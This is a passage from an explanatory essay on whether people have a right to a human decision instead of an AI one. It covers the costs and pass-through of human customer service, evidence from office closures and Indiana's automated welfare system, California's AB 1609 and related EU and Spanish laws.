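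Huq examines this view in detail but rejects a general right to a human decision. The version that is hardest to answer concerns people's participation in decisions. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan has argued that citizens owe the law loyalty only if it treats them as equals who share responsibility for its decisions. By this argument, a hearing matters even if it doesn't change the outcome. American law seems to partly reflect this idea, since it lets defendants represent themselves even when a lawyer would do better.

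Huq replies that courts allow self-representation only within strict limits, and that the law really protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for them. A human decision can also be humiliating. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and might find a machine easier to face. But Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to Allan, and says only that he doesn't find the claim compelling. Counting errors or hours can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what a state owes its citizens.

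A second argument is that people need a chance to give reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but warns against designing a whole system around it. After the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq also brings costs back into the discussion of rights by quoting Judge Henry Friendly's view that every additional safeguard uses limited resources, and that at some point its cost outweighs its benefit to the individual.

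Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human one. The system would need sound training data and would have to respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. Coglianese agrees, and predicts that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide.

Even Huq would leave decisions to people where machines have too little data, or where the decision has a moral element, as many court cases do. Writing in 2020, he saw no prospect of machines making moral decisions well. Today's AI can write a detailed moral argument, but that doesn't settle whether it should have the authority to send someone to prison. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers replacing appeal judges with AI, and tests the idea against the rule of law rather than cost.

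Huq also sees some merit in demanding that decisions rest on evidence about the individual. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but a friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were red. Huq thinks the owner's kind of guess may be good enough for predictions but is less suitable for blaming someone for a past event. Marta's claim also depends on a past event. An AI system that refuses it because most old stains come from slow leaks is guessing like the laptop's owner, while an adjuster who examines the pipe is more like the friend. Huq adds that an AI system need not rely only on such general patterns, since it could also have a close-up photograph of the break.

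Several scholars want stronger protection for individuals than Huq does. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human flaws are not enough to justify replacing people with machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions as well as regulation of whole systems. Their position allows for both audits and appeals. An audit can find a fault that affects hundreds of claims, but only Marta can tell the insurer about the plumber who repaired an earlier leak.

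Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that a right to a human decision is the wrong remedy, and concludes that the European version has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. But Adam-Prassl wants the law to find other ways to support human agency, whereas Huq mainly wants better machines. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights through moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision could therefore gain recognition without anyone showing that its benefits exceed its costs.

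A society can accept such a right for some decisions and still compare costs when deciding how to provide it. Suppose the law guaranteed everyone with a refused insurance claim a hearing by a person. The insurer could no longer ask whether Marta's hearing was worth $10, but it would still have to choose how thorough to make it. Rushing could be poor value. If a hurried $4 review corrected only one wrong refusal in eight, the 100 reviews in the invented example would correct two refusals at $200 each, compared with eight at $125 each for the $10 review.

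## Who ends up paying?

If the law guaranteed everyone with a refused claim a hearing by a person, Marta's insurer would have to pay for the extra adjusters. It could raise premiums, accept a lower profit, or hold down its staff's pay and give them more work. It could also hire too few adjusters, leaving customers to wait longer. A public office with the same duty usually has no prices to raise, so the money would have to come from taxpayers or from its other services.

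### From the insurer's costs to Marta's premium

Lawmakers can choose who is billed for a cost, but not who ends up bearing it. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, takes this point from the economics of tax. Suppose a £10 product comes to cost £1 more to supply. Buyers bear the whole increase if the price rises to £11, the seller bears it if the price stays at £10, and they share it if the price settles in between. In a competitive market, whichever side is less sensitive to price bears more of the increase. British drivers must have insurance by law, so they would probably bear most of a rise in car insurers' costs. Travel insurers have less room to raise prices, because holidaymakers can travel without cover.

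The split also depends on how many firms compete. In the simplest models, where each additional customer costs the same to serve, the share of an industry-wide cost that reaches customers is

1 ÷ (1 + θ × (1 + E))

Here θ measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly. With *n* identical firms that compete by choosing how much to sell, θ is 1 ÷ *n*. E measures the curvature of the demand curve, and is 0 if each pound added to the price loses the same number of customers.

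Suppose E is 0 and the hearings add £10 a year to the cost of each policy.

| Market | Rise in premium | Loss per policy for an insurer with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| One insurer | £5 | £5 |
| Four equal insurers, all with the duty | £8 | £2 |
| Perfect competition, all with the duty | £10 | £0 |
| Four equal insurers, one with the duty | £2 | £8 |

The monopolist absorbs half the cost because it makes a large profit on each customer and loses that profit whenever a higher price drives one away. Insurers in perfect competition have no spare profit, so the premium has to rise by the full £10. If only one of four insurers pays for hearings, its rivals hold the premium down and gain £2 a policy. An insurer that keeps adjusters by choice therefore bears most of the cost, unless its customers will pay extra for them. A law that covers every insurer moves most of the cost to customers.

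Real markets can behave differently. Ritz (2024), in *Does competition increase pass‐through?*, shows that market power can raise pass-through if each additional customer costs somewhat more to serve than the last. In human service, each additional customer may often cost less to serve, because large teams need fewer agents per call. If a higher premium drove customers away, those who remained would each cost more to serve, and the premium could rise by more than £10.

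Any flat increase is hardest on people who buy the cheapest cover. An extra £8 is 4% of a £200 premium but less than 1% of a £1,000 one.

### What happened when wages rose

Minimum wages provide useful evidence because they also make human work more expensive across a whole industry. *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?* (Harasztosi and Lindner, 2019) studied a large, lasting increase in Hungary and found that consumers paid about 75% of the cost and owners about 25%. Companies also replaced some workers with machinery, and more jobs disappeared in industries where raising prices was harder. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, companies employing only minimum-wage workers had 10% lower employment after four years than companies with no minimum-wage workers.

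American customers seem to have paid even more of the cost. *Who's Afraid of the Minimum Wage?* (Rao and Risch, 2024) used tax records to follow about 235,000 independent firms a year between 2010 and 2019, comparing firms in states that raised their minimum wage with similar firms in states that didn't. Wage bills in the most exposed industries rose by 7%, and the average surviving firm took in enough new revenue to cover the whole increase. But some of the least productive small restaurants closed, and more productive ones took their customers and made higher profits.

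Customers would probably also bear most of the cost of an industry-wide duty to provide people, while some small, weak firms would close. The comparison with a minimum wage is imperfect because a minimum wage raises the price of each hour of work, whereas a duty to provide people makes companies buy more hours. The duty also limits the replacement of workers by machines, which was one way Hungarian firms saved money. Companies with fewer ways to save might pass on more of the cost or meet the duty with rushed staff.

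### Time that no budget counts

When a public office has too few staff, its users lose time waiting. In the 2026 filing season, callers who reached staff at the US tax service spent a total of about 2.3 million hours on hold. At $12 an hour, that time was worth roughly $28 million, not counting the time of callers who hung up. None of this appears in the agency's accounts, so a government can cut staff and report a saving even if callers lose more than taxpayers gain.

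### Fees, shared prices and subsidies

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and 200 of them each ask to speak to a person once a year. If each conversation costs £12, someone has to pay £2,400 a year.

| Funding | Who pays | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each use | 200 callers, £12 each | Customers who never call | People with frequent problems or little money |
| One price for everyone | 1,000 customers, £2.40 each | People who need help | Customers who never call |
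| Public subsidy | Taxpayers, £2,400 in all | Callers and the insurer's other customers | Taxpayers who don't use the service |

A fee shortens the queue by discouraging trivial calls. Marta would gladly risk £12 to recover £4,000, but the fee would deter someone with a £15 claim and exclude anyone with an empty bank account. A fee can also make customers pay to correct the company's own mistakes. If it brings in more than the call costs, the insurer profits when its AI confuses people. Refunding the fee whenever the company was at fault would remove much of the incentive to leave the AI confusing, though customers would still need the money up front.

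With one price for all customers, human help works like insurance. Everyone pays a little, and those who run into trouble use it. Because the insurer bears the cost of each call, it has a reason to make its AI work well, but also to hide its phone number. Competition can undermine this arrangement. If a rival sells a cheaper AI-only policy and attracts 500 customers who never call, the other 500 have to pay £4.80 each instead of £2.40. Requiring every insurer to offer human help prevents this, but it makes confident users of AI pay for help they don't want.

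A subsidy makes most sense where callers have little money or where helping them also benefits other people, as with welfare and legal aid. Taxes can also take more from people who earn more, unlike a flat price. However, if the state pays a private company for every call, the company has little reason to reduce the need for calls. A government could avoid this by funding independent advisers instead. In Britain, Marta could ask Citizens Advice, a charity that receives public money, to explain her policy for free.

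### Companies that sell access to people

Some companies already charge customers who use a human agent. In January 2026 American Airlines charged $50 to book a ticket by phone with a person, and Hawaiian, JetBlue and Spirit charged $25, according to The Independent's *Some airlines charge passengers to speak to a human*. None of them calls this a fee for avoiding AI, and passengers who book online don't pay it. A marketing executive quoted in the article warns that such a charge must not become "a ransom to escape a broken system". An Italian tour operator says it is reasonable if the adviser adds real value.

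Meta is testing a subscription service, Meta One, that rations human help by plan. For businesses and creators, Meta lists no human support under Essential, one chat with a human agent a month under Advanced, five under Expert and unlimited chats under Max. In May, Quartz (2026) reported prices of $14.99 a month for Essential and $49.99 for Advanced in test markets such as Thailand and Morocco. The extra $35 pays for better placement in search results and other features as well as the chat. A small shop on the Advanced plan that depends on Instagram and has two problems in a month would have to wait or buy a more expensive plan.

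Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects AI to be the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact to be the "VIP experience", CX Dive reports. He compares this to furniture, where factory production made people value handmade pieces more. In the same interview, he said that everyone who wants a human connection should get it, according to CX Foundation (2026). If Klarna keeps to that, customers will be able to get human help on request, and "VIP" will describe the quality of that help more than who can have it.

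Companies have a commercial reason to offer human service to their best customers first. In three experiments with airline and bank customers, *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) found that gold and platinum members reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, even when the outcome was identical. But companies may be able to please these members without hiring anyone. *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"*, a summary by the researchers' own business school, NHH, reports that describing the chatbot with words such as "premium" and "personalized" helped. Neither approach helps a basic customer whose problem the chatbot can't solve.

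Companies charged for human help before today's AI existed, and some later dropped the fees. In an undated article, Consumer Watchdog says Wells Fargo used to charge $2 for calls that its automated system could have handled. The bank dropped the charge after deciding that customers should have more options. The travel company Expedia dropped a fee for phone bookings within months of introducing it.

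### How waiting and paperwork screen people out

An organisation that doesn't charge for human help can still limit demand by making it tiresome to get. Economists call such burdens ordeals. Eyal and Herlitz give examples from health care, including long waits, travel and form-filling.

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) make a respectable case that ordeals can help a government direct aid when it can't see who needs it most. Suppose a payment would give one applicant 100 units of wellbeing and another 10. If the effort of applying takes away 11 units, the first applicant still gains 89, but the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply. Without the ordeal, the two payments produce 110 units. With it, the government can give the second payment to someone whose need is as great as the first applicant's, and the two produce 178 after subtracting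 the effort of applying.

Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the argument requires the burden to deter people with little need more than people with great need. Waiting may achieve this if better-paid people have less time to spare. But if a form imposes a burden of 101 units on the needier applicant, because she is ill and reads poorly, and only 5 on the other, the less needy person applies and the needier one doesn't. Ordeals are also wasteful in a way that fees aren't, because somebody receives a £12 fee but nobody benefits from the hour an applicant spends in a queue.

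In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed 118 of its local offices. Staff there help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%.

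The closures therefore discouraged many people who would have qualified. Each postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. If all the lost awards would have gone to people who never applied, nearly four-fifths of those people would have been successful, compared with only about half of all applicants before the closures, judging by the percentages. Some of the lost awards may instead reflect people who still applied but did worse without help, which would also count against the closures. The largest falls were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

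People waited only about 5 minutes longer at neighbouring offices and drove about 10 minutes longer to reach them. For this extra time alone to explain why they gave up benefits, people who were undecided about applying would have to value their time at $100 an hour. That is hard to believe of people with low earnings, so the burden probably included difficulties other than lost time, such as the confusion of dealing with an unfamiliar office. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, 4% to the longer drive and 42% to other difficulties of switching offices.

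The closures cost society an estimated 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate depends on the government's own standard for who deserves benefits. If only the most severely disabled people deserve them, the closures did more good than harm.

Two other experiments, both cited by Deshpande and Li, support Nichols and Zeckhauser. In Indonesia, making households apply in person for welfare, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly put off the richer ones. In the United States, help with applying for food aid brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller payments.

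Events in Indiana suggest why the results conflict. In 2006 the state announced a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with an IBM-led group of companies, according to The Nation. Online forms and call centres replaced local caseworkers in two-thirds of the state's counties before failures ended the rollout in 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these counties with the rest. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food aid, 24% for cash aid and 4% for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

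Among new applicants, the system mostly put off less needy people, as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped such a burden would. But at renewal, it mostly removed recipients who were poorer, less educated and more disabled. Some of the harm lasted. Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it.

Indiana's system was a badly run mixture of call centres and web forms, so it is weak evidence about what today's AI would do. It is better evidence about the effect of removing the person who notices a missing document and rings to ask for it. According to Kleinman (2026), research has not yet settled whether burdens deter the right people. An insurer or benefits office that relies on queues to limit demand should check who gives up, particularly among people it already serves.

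### Will human attention become a luxury?

*Customer service in age of AI illustrates erosion of human support*, an opinion column in Mainebiz, predicts a new class divide in which richer people talk to a person and everyone else talks to a bot. It points out that banks already vary their service with the size of the customer's account. The opposite forecast is that AI will give poorer people help they never had. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that big businesses treat customers as ticket numbers because devoted attention has never been possible on a large scale, and that AI changes this.

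Before AI, some American doctors already offered a luxury tier of health care through "concierge" practices, which charge an annual fee for longer appointments and easier access. Adam Leive, Guy David and Molly Candon (2023) found that patients who joined these practices spent 30–50% more on health care, with no detectable effect on average death rates. People evidently pay for a doctor's attention, but those who can't afford it may lose less than they would expect from the price. However, they can lose their doctor if that doctor switches to a concierge practice.

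Some evidence from health care also supports the access forecast. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't find that patients recovered better. Patients also still saw a clinician, so the results don't show what would happen if AI replaced human care.

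Many people already face legal problems without human help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Even a mediocre AI adviser could help a tenant who would otherwise face eviction alone. But a bad one could make her lose the case, and she may be unable to tell the difference. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI met the standard of a human lawyer.

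Evidence from education supports both forecasts a little. The AI tutor in Sierra Leone brought individual help to classes that had little of it, but weaker students gained the least.

Both forecasts can come true, because poorer people could get better help than they have now while richer people buy something better still. The effect on poorer people depends most on whether AI provides help where nobody did before, as with most legal problems, or replaces a person, as in Indiana. It also depends on whether they can reach a person when the AI fails, because a wrong answer about rent or medicine does more damage to someone with no savings.

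### Older and disabled people, and people who are offline

Passengers can avoid American's $50 phone fee by using the website, but a passenger without internet access has to pay it. The head of a holiday-rental company told The Independent that many older people don't understand AI well enough to use it effectively. That is one executive's impression, and plenty of older people use AI with ease, so an age limit would be a poor way to decide who gets human help.

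Disabled people's needs also differ too much for one channel to suit everyone. A deaf customer may prefer a chatbot to a telephone call, and a blind customer may prefer a voice system to a printed form. A voice system may keep misunderstanding someone with slurred speech, while someone with a learning disability may need a patient person who can tell that she is lost. In Indiana, the loss of caseworkers did most harm to disabled people already receiving help, so a service that suits people when they apply may fail them later.

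One remedy is to exempt people who can't use the automated service from any fee. American rules stop airlines from charging for phone bookings when a disability prevents a passenger from using the website. But the passenger has to know about the exemption and mention the disability, which is a small burden. Dropping the fee for everyone avoids this, but then other customers pay for calls from people who could have booked online.

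AI can also remove barriers. A 2023 state report, cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1220* (2024), suggested that chatbots could guide people through public services in their preferred language and settle more problems at the first contact. Someone who speaks little English may otherwise face a long wait for an interpreter. But someone with neither a phone nor an internet connection still needs a staffed office.

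### Are call-centre jobs a cost or a benefit?

SB 1220 was a bill to stop state and local agencies from using AI to replace the core work of staff who answer calls about public benefits. The committee's analysis describes call-centre work as a source of upward mobility for people from disadvantaged backgrounds, because it can pay decently and often requires no degree. Two union organisations sponsored the bill, so it was meant to protect jobs as well as callers.

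Economists assessing a policy normally count wages as a cost, because the worker could be doing something else useful. The job benefits her only by the amount it improves on her next-best option. If an insurer's agent earns £15 an hour and could earn £13 elsewhere, keeping her job is worth £2 an hour to her. If the insurer kept her on solely for her benefit, its customers would pay £15 an hour for her to gain £2.

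This reasoning assumes that she finds the other job quickly, which many people don't. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were in trouble. Years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. If our agent's next job pays £11 after six months without work, keeping her job is worth far more than £2 an hour, especially in a town with few other employers. Retraining or income support might still help her more cheaply than paying her to answer calls that AI could handle just as well.

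Workers can also bear costs without losing their jobs. If AI leaves them only the long and distressing calls, their pay may not rise to match. Santens, a campaigner for a basic income, argues that the threat of replacement alone weakens workers' bargaining power, so wages stagnate and conditions get worse. Klarna's new arrangement shows how a company could keep human service while offering less secure work. It recruits enthusiastic customers to answer queries part-time, which Siemiatkowski likens to driving for Uber. He says that nobody lost their job when Klarna stopped using outsourced agents, because their employers moved them to other clients, but he is the only source CX Dive cites for this.

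AI can make the work better too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents improved most. Customers were also more polite to agents who had the assistant. A company could use that gain to shorten its queue, raise pay or employ fewer agents. Workers with little bargaining power can't count on a shorter queue or higher pay.

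## What do laws guaranteeing a human require?

California's AB 1609 gives customers of large companies a right to ask for a person. District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

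### California's 15-minute rule

The final text of the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, these customers must be able to ask for a person on every customer service channel the business offers, in an ordinary way such as saying "agent" or choosing a menu option. Business hours include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over a seven-day week.

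When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to one within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Someone who asks on a Friday afternoon may not speak to anyone until Monday. The text gives customers no right to insist on the 15-minute option, so a company could apparently offer everyone an appointment. Pharmacies can instead ring back within one business hour.

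After the customer reaches a person, the business must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. A company that sells online and has a phone line must post the number clearly on its website, and companies can't present a chatbot as a human. But no company has to open a channel it didn't already offer on 1 January 2027, and the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

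The law guarantees customers a conversation with a human, but that human needs no power to change a decision. It defines a "customer service agent" as any human employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service. If Marta lived in California, her insurer could comply by connecting her in ten minutes to someone who reads out the AI system's refusal.

Several organisations are exempt:

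- hospitals, for communications about care, appointments and billing
- credit reporting agencies
- telecoms and water companies that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules
- lines meant only for employees or other businesses.

The law also doesn't cover free services. It defines "services" as those that customers pay for, so it doesn't help someone locked out of a free social media account. The definition also excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" alongside a paid upgrade. A court may have to decide whether this excludes only the free version of a music app, for example, or the whole app, including for customers who pay.

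Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company that failed 1,000 customers could owe nearly $10 million if each counted as a separate violation, but at most $5,000 if the whole episode counted as one.

Companies also have a broad defence. They meet the good-faith requirement if they use "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. An insurer that planned its staffing sensibly but misjudged a busy month has probably obeyed the law, even if some callers waited an hour. The law also excuses companies for emergencies, computer outages and other events beyond their control.

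### How five minutes became 15

The bill began with much stricter limits. In January the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, announced a five-minute limit for online chat and telephone calls. The March version also capped total hold time at ten minutes, according to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the limits too rigid. An amendment on 14 April raised the limit to 15 minutes and required only a good-faith effort, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

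The longer limit may save companies little. By the Erlang C formula, a company with 100 six-minute calls an hour needs 12 agents to answer 95% of calls within 15 minutes, and 13 to do so within five. The change from a strict duty to a good-faith effort probably matters more. No realistic number of agents can guarantee that every caller gets through in five minutes, so even a well-staffed company would have risked penalties under a strict duty.

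Lawmakers dropped other customer protections before the bill was signed. One analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that required companies to estimate the wait and to let customers choose between an immediate connection and an appointment, and between text, email and telephone. The signed law has none of these requirements. Lawmakers also removed a required process for complaints from people who couldn't reach an agent, and the attorney general's power to write detailed regulations.

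Business groups asked for some of the changes. In June a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, referred to "our requested 'exclusive business lines' amendment", though it disliked how lawmakers had altered the wording. It still wanted lawmakers to address "arbitrary time clocks" and to make clear that companies didn't have to offer human help by phone. The final text makes this clear for companies without phone lines but keeps the time limits. The Assembly, the lower house, gave final approval on 31 August by 58 votes to 18, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

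### Which arguments had figures behind them

Zbur argued that chatbots struggle with problems that need judgement or empathy, and that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medicines, travel and utilities. When the bill passed the Assembly in May, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) added that consumers "often spend hours" in automated systems without getting useful help. A coalition of unions agreed, and accused companies of using chatbots to replace qualified staff for profit. These arguments are plausible, but neither Zbur nor the unions gave figures for how often chatbots fail or how much time a 15-minute rule would save.

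The supporters' figures came from opinion surveys. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites one in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. In another, 57% of consumers thought companies introduced AI assistants mainly to save money or cut jobs. The committee also writes in its analysis that "everybody hates" AI chatbots. That goes too far, since 78% of the Philippine job applicants given a choice picked an AI interview.

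The coalition led by CalChamber argued that consumers would ultimately bear the costs of the bill. In its April letter, CalChamber (2026) also warned that agents working against a clock would rush complex problems and take less care with sensitive data. This warning is a prediction rather than a finding, and it applies best to the early version of the bill, because an agent who has used up a ten-minute allowance has more reason to hurry than one with an hour.

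By May the limit was 15 minutes, but CalChamber still considered time limits unnecessary because businesses "have no incentive to extend hold times beyond what is necessary". HP had such an incentive when it imposed a compulsory 15-minute wait to push callers online.

The claim about costs is stronger, because the evidence on pass-through suggests that customers pay most of a cost that falls on a whole industry. The amount may be small, though. Suppose staff at a company with $500 million in revenue handle 500,000 contacts a year, and the law increases that number by 30%, as Gartner predicts AI regulation will do generally. At Gartner's median of $13.50 per contact, the additional 150,000 would cost about $2 million, or 40 cents on a $100 bill. The number of contacts is invented, and a company with many small customers would pay a larger share of its revenue. The good-faith defence and the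 option of appointments should keep the cost down.

InternetWorks, which represents online companies, objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike and would require phone support. By the time the Senate committee considered it in June, the bill already excluded free services and did not require companies without phone lines to add them. The objection about treating different services alike was stronger, because the same 15 minutes applies to a late parcel and a frozen bank account, although a customer whose account is frozen may be unable to buy food.

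### What European and other laws guarantee

The EU has no single rule like California's, and its courts have had to decide which means of contact are good enough. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a German insurer that sold car policies only online and gave customers an electronic enquiry form instead of a phone number (*Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen v deutsche internet versicherung*, case C-298/07). The court accepted the form, partly because staff answered within 30 to 60 minutes. But it said the insurer had to offer another way to communicate to customers who lost internet access and asked for one.

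In *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen v Amazon EU* (case C-649/17, 2019), the court similarly held that a shop didn't need a telephone line if customers could contact it directly and efficiently in another way, such as by online chat or by asking for a call back. The court didn't decide whether an AI chatbot alone would be enough. The EU has since changed the law so that online sellers must give customers a phone number and an email address. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, concludes that an AI chatbot can't be a company's only contact channel. But a published phone number doesn't guarantee that a person will answer.

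Financial customers have a clearer right. Since June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has covered people who buy financial services at a distance, for example online. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, describes Ireland's version as a right for shoppers to speak to someone over the phone. This overstates the right, because the directive doesn't cover ordinary shopping or require a phone call. A customer in Dublin with a claim like Marta's would also have to show that a refusal after the sale counts as a justified case.

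Spain has gone further on speed. Under a law passed in December 2025, large companies and suppliers of basic services such as water and energy can't rely only on automated answering, and must answer 95% of calls from people who want personal service within three minutes on average. The law gives them a year to comply. In the example with 100 calls an hour, answering 95% within three minutes takes 14 agents, two more than a 15-minute limit would require. Spanish companies must also settle most complaints within 15 working days.

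Two US senators proposed a national rule in 2025 that would require contact-centre agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The bill would protect American jobs more directly than AB 1609, which companies can satisfy with contractors overseas. It could also cost more, since many companies use overseas agents because their wages are lower.

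The table compares the main laws in force or about to take effect.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Customers of businesses with over $500 million in revenue | A conversation with a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Spain's customer service law | Customers of large companies and basic services | A person on the phone and an answer to complaints | 95% of calls within three minutes on average |
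| EU Directive 2023/2673 | People buying financial services at a distance | Human help before signing and sometimes afterwards | None |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Loan applicants whom a lender assesses by automated means | An explanation and a review by a person | None |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | People facing important decisions made only by machine | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | One month, or three in complex cases |

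### A conversation or a review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. It does not cover customer service as such. An organisation can make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

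Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply because an employee approved each decision, even if the employee never looked at the file. Data protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

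A right to talk to a human and a right to have a human review a decision solve different problems. A customer whose password has stopped working needs someone quickly and has no decision to contest, so AB 1609 would help them more. Marta can wait a few days, but she needs someone who can look at the plumber's report and pay her. Article 22 would help her more, provided a court agreed that refusing a £4,000 claim was serious enough for it to apply.

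Lawmakers have been loosening the limits on automated decisions while strengthening access to people. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need a special justification (a contract, legal authority or consent) to make most important decisions by machine. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

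Marta's insurer therefore has more freedom to let AI refuse her claim, but she can still ask for a person afterwards. This human-on-request safeguard helps only people who complain. The act also defines a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop an insurer from avoiding the rules by having an employee quickly sign off on the AI's decision.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a smaller change in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended Article 22 would let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that automation isn't necessary when staff could do the job. Customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

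A companion proposal would change when the EU's AI Act starts requiring organisations to tell people that certain high-risk AI systems are making or assisting decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. A delay would weaken the right to a review in practice, because people can't contest an AI decision if they think a person made it.

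### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would rewrite much of the EU's consumer law. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would "ensure access to human customer service". That would address a weakness the Commission had found when it reviewed existing law. EU consumers have no general right to demand a person when a company gives them a chatbot, as Inside Privacy explains. How much the new right helps them will depend on the same details as in California, including how long they wait and what the person they reach has the power to do.

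The proposal's limits on personalisation mainly protect children and vulnerable people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban adverts based on profiling if the company is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data. Companies also couldn't personalise prices in a way likely to harm someone they know is a minor or vulnerable, but they wouldn't have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable.

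These limits still allow most personalisation. A shop could use profiling to charge a healthy adult more because she rarely compares prices. The Commission's preferred option included a wider ban on adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising doesn't contain that ban. A narrow rule also has an advantage, because the ZipRecruiter study found that personalised prices would be lower for most customers, even though customers as a group would be worse off.

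The rules on AI agents are more original. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, sets out how they would work. The first time someone uses an agent that can make contracts, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract
- confirm only some contracts, using criteria they set, such as a maximum price
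- let the agent buy without confirmation.

Users could change the setting at any time. If the agent's provider earns money for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting. Suppose a shopper lets an agent buy anything under €50. The agent could reorder €20 of coffee without asking, but would have to ask before buying a €60 grinder. If the coffee seller paid the agent's provider a commission, the agent would have to disclose that and ask before reordering the coffee too.

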